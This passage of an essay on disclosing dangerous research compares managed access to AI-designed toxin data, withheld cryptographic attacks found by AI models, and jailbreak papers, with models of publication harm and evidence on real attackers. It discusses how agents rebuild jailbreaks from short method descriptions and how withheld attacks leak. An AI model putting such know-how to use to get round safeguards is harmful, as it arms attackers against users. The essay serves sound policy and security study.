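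In Microsoft Research's *When AI Meets Biology*, Horvitz says the authors also gave IBBIS an endowment to store and distribute the material in perpetuity, with provision for another trusted organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. The endowment solves the problem of long-term funding, which a grant would only postpone, since dangerous data can easily outlast a three-year project.

It also means the authors fund the gatekeeper, IBBIS, and one of them works there. A scientist who suspects that the 97% is wrong has to request the evidence from an organization with ties to the study. Nothing suggests that IBBIS would refuse a critic, and the duty to give reasons would make an unfair refusal easier to spot. But adding an outside body to hear appeals would be an easy improvement.

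The rules for ending the secrecy are vaguer. Horvitz says the scheme allows declassification "when risks subside", but gives no date or test. The risk might never clearly subside, because better design tools could make the old sequences easier to improve on while better screening makes them easier to catch.

### The botulinum sequence withheld in 2013

An earlier case had a much clearer condition for release. In October 2013 Jason Barash and Stephen Arnon of the California Department of Public Health reported in *The Journal of Infectious Diseases* that bacteria from a baby with botulism made what seemed to be a new type of botulinum toxin. Botulinum toxins are among the most poisonous substances known, and existing antitoxins did not work properly against this one in the first tests. The journal normally expected authors to put gene sequences in a public database, but after the researchers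 consulted several US government agencies, the journal let them withhold this sequence until there was a treatment.

Other government scientists found that the toxin was a hybrid of two known types, and that the standard antitoxin for one of them, type A, neutralised it. Because a treatment already existed, there was no longer a reason for secrecy, and the sequence was public by 2015.

Barash and Arnon had good reason to be cautious, because publishing the sequence of an untreatable poison would have been a serious mistake and waiting a year or so did comparatively little harm. But the alarm rested on a finding that other laboratories could not check from the paper. If the restriction had applied until the danger had "subsided", with nobody assigned to test an antitoxin, the sequence might still be secret. A future scheme could easily combine the IBBIS scheme's better access for outsiders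 with the 2013 arrangement's clearer conditions for ending the restriction. For example, it could require the committee to reconsider each tier every year and publish its reasons.

### Use and criticism since 2025

There seem to be no public figures for how many people have applied to IBBIS or how many it has refused. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether the scheme is strict, lenient or unused. IBBIS could publish yearly totals and the general reasons for refusals without revealing anything dangerous.

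The clearest sign of further use is that Wittmann and colleagues also put the supplementary data for their 2026 follow-up under managed access through IBBIS. They published the paper openly, including a general account of where the software performs worse. Alexanian said in 2025 that IBBIS was talking to other groups about similar arrangements for their data.

In January 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security nonprofit, proposed extending managed access from data to the design software. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) would apply stricter checks to riskier tools. NTI interviewed more than 20 experts and treated equitable access and security as equally important principles. Equity matters because a researcher at a small university in a poor country may find it harder than someone at Microsoft to convince a committee that they are legitimate.

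Some scientists dislike the move towards restricted access. Baker and Church (2024), in *Protein design meets biosecurity*, argued that funders and publishers should discourage people from using biosecurity "as an excuse to not share new methods and advances". They preferred to screen and record all DNA orders, which would put the control at the point where a design becomes a physical object. David Baker was aware of the problem, having helped to organise the 2023 workshop. Their argument predates the IBBIS scheme and is partly compatible with it, since the scheme's restricted data are meant to improve screening.

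Delay is a more serious objection to managed access when many people need the material. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) praises a proposal to restrict the riskiest data on pathogens, then asks how it would have worked at the start of the pandemic. Scientists around the world began designing tests and vaccines within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, and even an efficient committee could have delayed them. The toxin data are a much easier case because only a small number of specialists need them, and few of those specialists need them urgently.

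Ticong reports that Drew Endy of Stanford was concerned that a focus on software flaws could distract people from secret state weapons programmes. A state with its own laboratories could avoid commercial DNA companies, so neither the fix nor the access scheme would do much to stop it.

### Would it work for jailbreak papers?

Managed access suited the toxin study largely because most defenders did not need the sequences an attacker would want. DNA companies needed updated software, and governments needed to know how often the old software failed. Only people who build or test screening tools needed the sequences, and there are few enough of them for a committee to check. Jailbreaks are different because the developer needs the working prompt or method to fix the model, and an attacker wants the same thing.

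The restricted material is also too large to pass on from memory. It includes tens of thousands of sequences, so a leak would involve copying files, which a confidentiality agreement can at least clearly forbid. But someone who has read about a simple jailbreak can pass it on in a sentence or two, perhaps without meaning to, and nobody could trace it. Wu and colleagues' system could often produce a working jailbreak from a single paragraph on the method. Restricting the rest of a paper achieves little if that paragraph is public, but if it is withheld, reviewers may say what *Science* said about the first toxin paper.

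A leak from IBBIS would not be a disaster by itself. Whoever obtained the material would still have to get the DNA past patched screening software and produce the protein, which might not work. James Diggans of Twist told reporters that "close to zero" people had tried to order malicious proteins. By contrast, people try jailbreaks all the time, and a leaked one works immediately for anyone with access to a vulnerable model.

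Paper-to-code agents weaken even the toxin scheme's third tier. That tier protects code that joins freely available tools, and a good agent may be able to rebuild much of it from a general description. The second tier should last longer, because the record of what got through came from running the companies' own screening systems, and an agent cannot work out those results by reading the paper.

The same distinction applies to jailbreaks, where managed access could help by covering large collections of tuned prompts, records of which ones defeat which current models, and models trained to write new attacks. These are bulky, hard to reconstruct from a summary and useful mainly to specialists. MLCommons already reserves such material for auditors and trusted researchers. A tiered scheme would probably have put the attack-writing model from *ADVERSA* behind the strictest check. An elaborate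 attack might also qualify for managed access if its paper leaves out many settings, since it is harder to rebuild from the text.

For a jailbreak that fits in a paragraph, a private report to the developers and a temporary embargo would achieve nearly everything that managed access could. Even for material that suits managed access, somebody would have to set up the service in advance. The toxin team had time to spend more than a year designing its arrangement, but most of the models in a jailbreak paper would be out of date after that long.

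## Cryptographic attacks withheld in 2026

Scientists have to apply for access to check the withheld part of the toxin study. Cryptographers can sometimes avoid this by publicly proving a claim while keeping the method secret. Google tried such a proof in March 2026. Anthropic published two attacks in full in July, so it didn't need one. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced a more serious discovery without any public proof.

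| Date | What the attack affects | Published | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March | Elliptic-curve cryptography, once someone builds a large quantum computer | Estimates and a zero-knowledge proof | The design of the attack |
| 28 July | HAWK, a proposed standard, and a weakened version of the AES cipher | Full papers | Nothing important |
| 5 December | Unnamed cryptography in use today | A warning | The target, the methods and the exact dates |

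Elliptic-curve cryptography protects much of the web and authorises Bitcoin payments. Each user has a public key, which anyone can see, and a matching private key. Someone who could work out the private key from the public one could impersonate the user or spend their bitcoins. No published method lets ordinary computers do this in a practical amount of time at the usual key size of 256 bits. A large enough quantum computer could do it with Shor's algorithm, but nobody has built one.

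### Google's hidden circuits

Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, lowered the estimate of how large a quantum computer would have to be to break elliptic curve cryptography. They designed two circuits, which are lists of operations for a quantum computer. They estimated that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, could run either circuit in minutes. Earlier estimates were about 20 times higher.

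The team published the estimates but not the circuits. Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, said Google had talked to the US government and wanted people to be able to check the result without getting "a roadmap for bad actors". They also wanted to support their estimates with evidence because the value of cryptocurrencies depends on public confidence, and an alarming estimate that nobody could check might do damage by itself.

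The evidence was a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a claim is true without revealing why. Suppose Ana has a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and wants to convince a colour-blind friend that they are different colours. The friend holds one in each hand, puts both hands behind his back, and either swaps the balls or doesn't. When he shows them again, Ana says whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and the chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the friend can be confident that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which one is red.

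Google used a computer program in place of the friend. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* explains that the program ran a secret circuit on 9,024 random inputs, checked the answers, and counted the qubits and the Toffoli gates, which are the operations that take the most resources. The proof let anyone confirm that Google had a circuit that passed this test within the stated limits.

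The proof covered only part of Google's headline claim. The program tested only a circuit for adding two points on the curve, a step the full attack repeats many times. The estimate of 500,000 qubits also depends on assumptions about future hardware, which the program could not test.

### A forged proof and a real copy

Two weeks after Google's announcement, the security company Trail of Bits published a forged proof of a better circuit, which it had made by exploiting bugs in Google's program. One bug let circuits use Toffoli gates that the program didn't count. Another let circuits erase information in a way that a real quantum computer cannot. The forged proof passed Google's check, and nobody could have distinguished it from a genuine one by examining the proof alone.

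| Circuit for one point addition | Qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|
| Google, fewer qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million |
| Google, fewer gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million |
| Trail of Bits, forged | 1,164 | 0 |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million |

A circuit with no Toffoli gates would have made specialists suspicious, but Trail of Bits could have claimed a more believable number. Google fixed the program, and its scientific claims were unaffected. Until the fix, though, the original proof was weaker evidence than it appeared, because readers had to trust that Google had not used the same bugs, even by accident.

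Trail of Bits could find the bugs because Google had published the checking program, which is a good reason to keep such programs public even when everything else is secret. With a zero-knowledge proof, readers don't have to trust the researcher's word, but they still have to trust the software.

The last two rows of the table come from *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026). Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, designed circuits that need about 1.5% more qubits than Google's but 6.5% to 10% fewer Toffoli gates. The paper and code are public. According to *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (Ivezic, 2026), Google's secret had lasted 63 days.

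Neither Schrottenloher's abstract nor Ivezic's account mentions AI agents, so a human specialist seems to have done this work. Agents may have joined the effort later, after the secret was already out. *ECDSA.Fail* (2026) describes an open competition to shrink the same kind of circuit, and its subtitle calls the work "open autoresearch", a term for letting AI agents run experiments.

Craig Gidney, who designed Google's circuits, had found the improvement about a year before Schrottenloher's paper. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) recalls that he planned to publish it, as he had with similar improvements, but met "pushback on the wisdom of publishing". The design therefore stayed secret for about ten months before Google announced that it existed, but for only two months afterward.

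This suggests that people started looking for the design because of the announcement. According to Ivezic, Gidney thinks they did, because refusing to share a solution draws attention to the problem, and knowing that a solution exists can remove the hardest part of finding it. Anyone who wanted the details could also learn from the announcement whom to pressure.

Other explanations are possible, though. In October 2025 Google's team had described the main technique in a paper on a different subject, so a reader only had to connect it to this problem. Schrottenloher was already a leading specialist on the problem. A team in China also published related work within days of Google's announcement, probably too soon to have been a response. Someone might have found the design in 2026 even if Google had said nothing.

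Gidney concluded, "We should just publish openly," which seems right for this attack. No existing computer can run the circuits, so nobody could have used them, and two months is short compared with the years it takes to replace cryptography. Meanwhile, engineers planning that replacement had to rely on a proof with bugs in it. The argument would be weaker if someone were about to finish a suitable quantum computer.

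### Two attacks published in full

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported two attacks that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found. The first was on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, which lets people verify who sent a message. HAWK had survived two years of expert review, and NIST was considering it for its post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers.

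The model found, developed and checked the attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The person supervising it was not an expert in this kind of cryptography and mostly gave advice on managing the project. The attack effectively halves the length of HAWK's keys. For the smallest version, it cuts the expected work from 2<sup>64</sup> steps to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to break. HAWK's designers could double the key size, but doing so would remove much of the efficiency that made the scheme attractive.

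The second attack was on AES, the most widely used block cipher. The version with 128-bit keys scrambles data in ten rounds, and researchers often study weakened versions with fewer. The new attack works on a seven-round version and is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. It is still impractical, because the attacker would have to get the victim to encrypt 2<sup>105</sup> messages of the attacker's choosing.

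Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June. It also gave copies of its findings to the US government and industry partners before publishing the attack and notifying NIST's public mailing list on 28 July. It released both papers, code that demonstrates the HAWK attack, and the model's written reasoning for the main idea in the AES attack. HAWK was an easy case for openness because nobody depended on it yet, and NIST needed to know about the weakness before deciding whether to adopt it.

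Researchers could check the HAWK attack by running it to see whether it recovered a key. Nobody can run the AES attack, so two Anthropic researchers studied the method for nearly a month before they were confident in it, although the model had found it in only a week. They were not cryptographers, and specialists would presumably have been faster. Still, their experience is a reason for caution about results that companies keep secret, because AI models can make convincing mistakes and few people can read a withheld result and might notice them.

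Anthropic ended its July announcement by asking what researchers should do if a model found a weakness in cryptography that people were using, a question that became urgent within months. The company suggested that universities, governments and industry would need to answer it together.

### The December warnings

On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the government's most sensitive systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. The advisory, as quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected some cryptography in use. The agency called these discoveries, together with quantum computing, "a significant threat".

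That same day, the NSA and two other US agencies confirmed the discoveries in a joint statement but said that recent advances in AI did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" to the affected cryptography. Eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, supported the call to move faster. A mathematician who studies cryptography told Paoletto that such a warning was "quite rare" (*Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

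The two official messages can both be true. Valsorda (2026) suggested in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that the attack might be barely practical and too expensive for most organisations to carry out. In that case, a few valuable targets would be at risk immediately, and everyone else would be at risk only if the attack improved. But readers had to work this out for themselves, and the agencies did not confirm it.

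On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The researchers had promptly told the government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". The companies said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and were not an immediate threat to the public. Both said they would move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than planned.

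The companies said they did the research because they needed to know what their models could do before releasing them, because early discovery gives defenders time, and because other countries' laboratories could find the same weaknesses. They gave less explanation for withholding the findings, and did not say what harm they expected from publication. They had restricted access to the findings and were strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping with new attacks on widely used cryptography.

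Investors reacted before the companies had explained much. Constantin reported in *Prince* (2026) that Bitcoin fell to a two-year low after the NSA's warning. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay reported in *The world is not ending* (2026) that other cryptocurrencies also fell sharply, while shares in cybersecurity companies rose. A US official tried to calm people by saying, "Bank accounts are not being drained. People don't need to hoard food."

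The joint statement did not help Bitcoin's price much either. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that the price rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700, then lost the gain by mid-afternoon. Babbush and Neven had worried in March that claims nobody can check could cause this kind of damage. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, reported that increasingly dire speculation had filled an "information vacuum", including fears that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable.

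Some of the confusion came from an unrelated theoretical attack that Anthropic had published on 30 November. It targeted structured lattices, the mathematics behind some of the new post-quantum methods. In SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), Steven Bellovin of Columbia University joked that using the attack would take a quantum computer larger than the universe. Many people still mistook it for the secret finding.

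### How readers guessed the target

Within hours of the NSA's warning, Valsorda, who maintains widely used cryptographic software, inferred that the companies had found an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves. He based this on the NSA's guidance, which told organisations to find and replace several methods, including most 256-bit curves, but accepted a larger curve, P-384, and an older method, RSA, as temporary alternatives. He also thought the attack probably ran on ordinary computers, because the NSA would otherwise have mentioned progress in building quantum ones.

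This was a good guess, but the evidence for it was weaker than it first appeared. Matishak and Martin pointed out in *Feds* (2026) that the guidance did not describe any of those methods as broken, and the NSA had not approved them for its most sensitive systems. Another cryptographer, quoted in int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026), noted that the agency had dropped the most common 256-bit curve a decade earlier. The curve's absence from the list of alternatives might therefore have been routine.

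On 3 December Bruce Schneier reported hearing from a reliable source that the same curve, P-256, was "broken", which to cryptographers means weaker than expected. By 5 December, *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific* (Cook, 2026) was discussing a rumour about how much weaker. If the rumour was true, breaking a 256-bit key would take trillions of times less work than before but still cost between $10 million and $1 billion. Two days later, AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic and OpenAI findings on elliptic curve encryption alarm NSA* (2026) summarised a *New York Times* report, based on unnamed sources, that Anthropic had found a flaw in elliptic-curve cryptography in October and OpenAI had largely reproduced it in November.

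None of this is confirmed, and several of the hints could have come from the same few people. If the reports are right, the target became public within five days, along with the rough dates that the companies had declined to give. The method is still secret, as far as anyone knows.

The leak was hard to avoid because replacing a cryptographic method takes work by thousands of organisations, and they need to know which method to replace. The agencies could have told everyone to move straight to the post-quantum standards, which would have revealed little. But many organisations cannot do that quickly, so the NSA listed temporary alternatives, and the list pointed to the probable target. DNA companies, by contrast, could fix their screening software without telling customers which toxins had got through.

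Knowing the target helps an attacker much less than having the method. A hint was enough for an agent to exploit the cohttp flaw, but that flaw was a familiar type. Mathematicians have studied elliptic curves for decades, and an attacker who knows only that a weakness exists might still spend years looking for it. However, two companies apparently found the weakness within about a month of each other. If another company has an equally strong model, it might need little more help than a confirmed target.

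### Checking a secret claim

There is good evidence that the December discovery is real. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the NSA examined it and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre called it new and valid. The British agency had learned of it from the NSA, so its judgement may not be fully independent. The companies also decided to spend money moving their own systems years early, which is more convincing evidence than their written statements.

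Outsiders most need to know how serious the withheld attack is, but they cannot check. A small business can replace its cryptography at a normal pace if an attack costs $100 million per key, but should do it immediately if the cost is $1,000. int08h adds that an attack that needs many signatures from one device would be much less alarming than one that needs only the public key.

Even people who had been briefed gave different advice. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, told people to assume that the problem affected both elliptic curves and RSA, while the NSA accepted large RSA keys as a temporary alternative. Prince may have been more cautious, but readers could not tell whether that explained the difference.

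The companies could have offered better evidence without revealing the method. The SHA-1 team had proved its claim with two files, and a similar test exists for elliptic curves. Independent cryptographers could publish a public key, keep the private key secret, and ask the companies to find it. The key would have to be short enough to break with a reasonable amount of computation but too long for anyone to break with known methods. Success would show that the companies had a real improvement, and the amount of computation they needed would help others estimate the danger to full-size keys.

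A zero-knowledge proof might also work, if someone could write a program to test the attack and others could inspect it for bugs. Either approach would confirm the attack's target. That was a good reason to avoid both on 2 December, but it became weaker each day as the rumours converged on elliptic curves.

A third option is to use trusted reviewers. Before publishing its lattice papers, Anthropic showed them to the government and to the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a group of outside cryptographers. The group judged the work interesting but no threat to cryptography in use. Such reviewers could examine the secret finding and publish an estimate of the resources the attack requires, which would help people plan without revealing the method. They would have to be free to disagree with the companies and the government in public.

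### Who knows the method

A small team knew about Google's circuits, including academics and a researcher from the Ethereum Foundation, which supports a major cryptocurrency. Two competing AI companies and at least two governments have the December findings, and some other companies have been briefed. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, understands that outside experts who know about the findings have promised secrecy and could lose access to further information if they speak. This may prevent the people best able to correct a false rumour from doing so.

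NIST, which sets the civilian standards, published only a short statement that named no methods. Most of the useful technical information came from the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust because it also breaks codes. The NSA has reason to want a weakness fixed in American systems but left in foreign ones. Soghoian also asks whether the agency already knew about the weakness. There is no public evidence that it did, and its long-standing preference for larger curves has an innocent explanation, since larger keys are safer against attacks in general.

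The US government has a process for deciding when to disclose flaws that its agencies discover. Soghoian thinks it favours secrecy and probably does not cover mathematical attacks. The companies' joint statement does not set a publication date or identify who will choose one. By contrast, vendors know Project Zero's deadline from the day it reports a flaw to them, and even the botulinum researchers had a clear condition for releasing their sequence.

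In July Anthropic helped release CryptanalysisBench, a public test of how well AI models can break ciphers, so that others could study the subject. By December Anthropic and OpenAI were making their models refuse some of this code-breaking work. The refusals should slow attackers who rely on those models, but they also make it harder for independent cryptographers to check the companies' claims or find related weaknesses.

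The research itself may have stopped for now. *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays reports by Axios and Reuters that the Trump administration asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to pause it, and that all three did. The government feared, among other things, that China could steal the results. A pause leaves less to steal, but it also delays finding other weaknesses that defenders need to fix. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI had cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries.

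It is unclear how long the method will stay secret. Anthropic says models could do almost no work of this kind a year before the HAWK result. Other developers may therefore catch up quickly. Replacing the affected cryptography will take much longer. An order President Trump signed in June requires US agencies to move their most important systems to post-quantum encryption by 2030 and to post-quantum signatures by 2031, and they have until 2035 to finish. NIST plans to shorten its timetable, but even a much faster move would take years.

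Soghoian warned that rushing the move to new encryption methods can take important systems offline. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, described the work as a strategic priority, not an emergency. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported similar advice from other experts, who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still wanted businesses to adopt the new methods quickly.

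Publishing the method could do some harm even after everyone has switched to new encryption. Spies can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them later, and nobody can update the encryption on copies they have already made. Bellovin notes that the NSA has secrets it wants to keep for 75 years or more, whereas most people will not care if someone reads their shopping history in 2101. If the companies publish when it is safe for nearly everyone else, they could still expose old government messages, so the NSA may want them to wait longer.

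## What the cases share and where they differ

In most of these cases, the people who found an attack also decided how much of it to release, sometimes after talking to a government or a journal. The results depended largely on what a reader could do with the text, and on how soon a fix became available or someone else found the same attack.

| Case | What the text alone enables | Fix | Rediscovery by others | Who decided on release | What followed |
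|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-1 collision | Experts could rebuild the attack, and two sample files let anyone make more pairs | A block on colliding files within days, replacement over years | Outsiders offered a tool after 3 days | The research team | Broken code repositories, then a script to protect them |
| Jailbreak papers | A working attack in about half an hour | Partial for hosted models, none for downloaded copies | Unmeasured | The authors, then the team that rebuilt their attacks | 30 runnable attacks are public |
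| Jailbreak benchmarks | Ready-made prompts from JailbreakBench, almost nothing from MLCommons | Same as for jailbreak papers | Most of the attacks were already public | Each benchmark's team | Researchers reused JailbreakBench, but few people can check MLCommons's results |
| Project Zero's reports | Usually one link in a longer attack | 97% within 104 days | Attackers often found the same flaws | Project Zero, by a fixed rule | Vendors patched faster |
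| cohttp flaw | An exploit in under a minute, from a rough description | About a week for the library, longer for programs that contain it | Matching requests came about 10 minutes after the fix went public | The maintainer | Probes from unknown senders |
| H5N1 papers | A method that still needs a laboratory and trained people | No quick one | Two groups succeeded at about the same time | An advisory board, governments and journals | Both papers appeared with their methods |
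| AI-designed toxins | A general method, with DNA orders and laboratory work still to do | A first fix in about two weeks | Unknown | The authors, with officials, companies and a journal | An open paper, with the riskiest data for vetted applicants |
| Google's quantum circuits | Nothing until someone builds a large quantum computer | Years | 63 days | Google, after talking to the US government | A forged proof, then a similar public design |
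| HAWK attack | An attack on a scheme that nobody relied on yet | Longer keys, which cost efficiency | Experts had missed it for two years | Anthropic | NIST learned of the weakness before choosing a standard |
| December's cryptographic finding | Unknown | Years | About a month, according to unnamed sources | Two companies, in consultation with the US government | Rumours converged on a target within days |

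The evidence on rediscovery is the weakest. A few cases have dates, but nobody has measured how often other people find the same jailbreak or how long they take. This is a serious gap because the case for withholding an attack depends heavily on those two figures.

Among published attacks, only jailbreaks of open-weight models both can be carried out from the text alone and exploit a weakness that nobody can fix in every copy of the model.

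### Who gains from a published attack

Shevlane and Dafoe weigh how much a publication helps attackers against how much it helps defenders. They ask whether defenders could have got the knowledge anyway, how many more people will work on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it would be to distribute to everyone who needs it.

This helps explain why full publication suited HAWK. The scheme's designers and the agency judging it could both act on the details. A blueprint for a uranium centrifuge, one of Shevlane and Dafoe's examples, helps someone make a bomb but not build a better bunker. A jailbreak of a hosted model is more like the HAWK attack, because the company needs the exact prompt to work on a fix, while a jailbreak of an open-weight model is more like the centrifuge blueprint.

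A publication can also help just by alerting defenders to a problem, but that does little good if they already know about it. Every large AI company knows that people can jailbreak its models, so another paper on a familiar kind of jailbreak has to help in some other way, such as by showing that a supposed fix doesn't work.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. Their main reason was that AI can exploit social habits that nobody can patch centrally, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone. This reason applies poorly to jailbreaks. They also left out benefits unrelated to security, so their framework alone is not enough to decide whether to publish.

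Agents probably change which readers a paper helps most. They bring less skilled people into this "Goldilocks zone" because the agents can do much of the building. They may also take some experts out of it, because an expert with a good agent can find more attacks without the paper.

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) names different ways true information can be dangerous. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, and an idea hazard comes from a general idea. Bostrom notes that an idea may be all the guidance "a suitably prepared developer requires", because the developer can work out the details. With an agent, many more readers can work out the details, so withholding them is less useful, and anyone trying to prevent misuse has to worry about the idea too.

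An attention hazard comes from pointing people towards something potent, even if it is already public. Google's announcement of its secret circuits and the NSA's list of temporary alternatives may each have done this. Bostrom warns that clumsy suppression can make the problem worse, and gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. A researcher who announces that a method is too dangerous to publish takes a similar risk.

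### When the least cautious person decides

Suppose several teams find the same attack and all want to do what is best for everyone. If publishing would do more harm than good, most of them may realise this, but the team that most underestimates the harm will publish anyway, even if it is not generally reckless. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

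In their model, each team's estimate of the value of publishing equals the true value plus a random error. If each team has a probability p of wrongly thinking that publication is worthwhile, the probability that at least one of N teams publishes is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A single team would then publish about 16% of the time. The probability that at least one team publishes rises to about 50% with four teams and 82% with ten.

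AI makes N larger if it helps more people find the same attack. The model assumes that their errors are independent, but researchers who read the same papers and ask the same AI models for advice may make the same mistake. Shared mistakes make it less likely that one team will act differently from the rest, but more likely that all of them will be wrong.

The obvious remedy is for the teams to talk to each other, but they may still be deciding whether to tell anyone about the attack. Without talking, each team can require a larger apparent benefit before it publishes. In one version of the model, the best threshold rises from 0.54 with two teams to 1 with four. Teams can also vote or leave the decision to one person. Bostrom and colleagues found that even letting the tallest person decide worked well in their simulations, though this doesn't protect against that person's biases.

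Bostrom and colleagues also raise a good objection to their own argument. Much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whom their contemporaries would have outvoted. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, builds on that concession. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful mavericks may be easier to remember, and that earlier scholars may have been too deferential anyway. Scientists now win prizes for being first, so they need less encouragement to act alone. The reply is convincing for academic attack research, where people build careers on publications.

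This argument is less convincing inside a company, where a manager, a lawyer or a government contact may be able to stop a paper. If each of them has a veto, the most cautious person decides, and useful work stays secret for too long. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same problem in reverse. Gidney's improved circuit, which stayed unpublished after colleagues objected, may be an example. A good procedure therefore has to prevent any one person from releasing or blocking a paper alone.

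### A simple model of the harm

The harm that a release adds can be written as:

extra capable attackers × harm per attacker per day × days until a fix or independent rediscovery

The clock stops at rediscovery because attackers would have had the method from then on anyway. Publication can also prevent harm by getting people to fix the weakness sooner:

attackers who already had the method × harm per attacker per day × days by which publication speeds up the fix

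If both groups do equal harm per day, whether publication is a good idea depends on whether the release adds more attacker-days than it removes. The amount of harm per day affects only how much is at stake. Shevlane and Dafoe similarly note that higher potential harm amplifies the effect of disclosure in either direction.

All the numbers in the table below are invented, based on the assumption that turning a paper into code used to cost $20,000 in skilled labour and now costs $20 in agent time. This raises the number of extra capable attackers from 10 to 500 for the two jailbreaks, but only from 2 to 4 for the cryptographic flaw, because few organisations could afford to run that attack even with the code.

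| | Patchable jailbreak | Jailbreak of an open-weight model | Flaw in deployed cryptography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra attackers if code costs $20,000 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Extra attackers if code costs $20 | 500 | 500 | 4 |
| Harm per attacker per day | $100 | $100 | $1 million |
| Days until a fix or rediscovery | 10 | 200 | 300 |
| Attackers who already had the method | 50 | 50 | 1 |
| Days by which publication speeds up the fix | 60 | 0 | 400 |
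| Harm prevented | $300,000 | $0 | $400 million |
| Harm added if code costs $20,000 | $10,000 | $200,000 | $600 million |
| Harm added if code costs $20 | $500,000 | $10 million | $1.2 billion |
| Net effect if code costs $20,000 | $290,000 less harm | $200,000 more harm | $200 million more harm |
| Net effect if code costs $20 | $200,000 more harm | $10 million more harm | $800 million more harm |

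Cheap code reverses the answer only for the patchable jailbreak. Publishing it immediately is worthwhile if that adds fewer than 300 attackers, but the researcher could also report it privately and set a deadline. Suppose the developer would fix the jailbreak in 10 days after immediate publication, 20 days after a private report with a deadline, and 70 days with no deadline. The private report with a deadline would then prevent $250,000 of harm compared with having no deadline, and add almost none. Immediate publication would have been slightly better than this report when code was expensive, but the report is far better when code is cheap.

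For the open-weight model, publication does harm at either price of code, and the harm is 50 times greater at the lower price. The estimate of zero harm prevented is a little too low, because companies that host the model could add filters after reading the paper and customers could choose a safer model.

The result for cryptography depends on how many attackers already have the method, which outsiders seldom know. If there were two instead of one, publication would prevent $800 million of harm, making it worthwhile with expensive code but not with cheap code. A warning without the method might also achieve most of the speedup in replacement, as the companies and agencies seem to have hoped in December. Publishing the method would then help only as much as it sped up replacement further.

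The example changes only the cost of writing code, but agents will probably also help people rediscover attacks. If rediscovering the open-weight jailbreak took 4 days instead of 200, the harm added by publishing when code is cheap would fall to $200,000, the same as when code is expensive and rediscovery is slow. The world would be no safer, but the decision to publish would matter much less. It is therefore among the most important things to measure whether agents improve faster at building attacks from papers or at finding them unaided.

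The model also stops counting harm once one group rediscovers the method. This can understate the harm, because one group's rediscovery doesn't give the method to everyone. A faster fix also protects people from later discoverers, a benefit of publication that the model leaves out. The model also assumes that everyone who could use an attack would use it.

### Do real attackers use academic attacks on AI?

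Most attackers seem not to need the powerful methods that researchers publish. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) reported in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that attackers used simple tactics against machine-learning systems while researchers were publishing powerful mathematical ones. Most people had not yet used a chatbot then, but newer evidence suggests the same.

In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) studied cybercrime forums using a collection of more than 100 million posts and chat messages. Members often asked for jailbreaks, but by late 2024 they were frustrated because working methods were hard to find and usually lasted only days. Many switched to downloadable models, which stayed vulnerable to well-known jailbreaks but were slower and generally much less useful. Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that novices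 were using jailbroken models to build working tools. They compare laboratory jailbreaks to Rowhammer, a complex hardware attack that is well known to researchers but largely absent from real crime.

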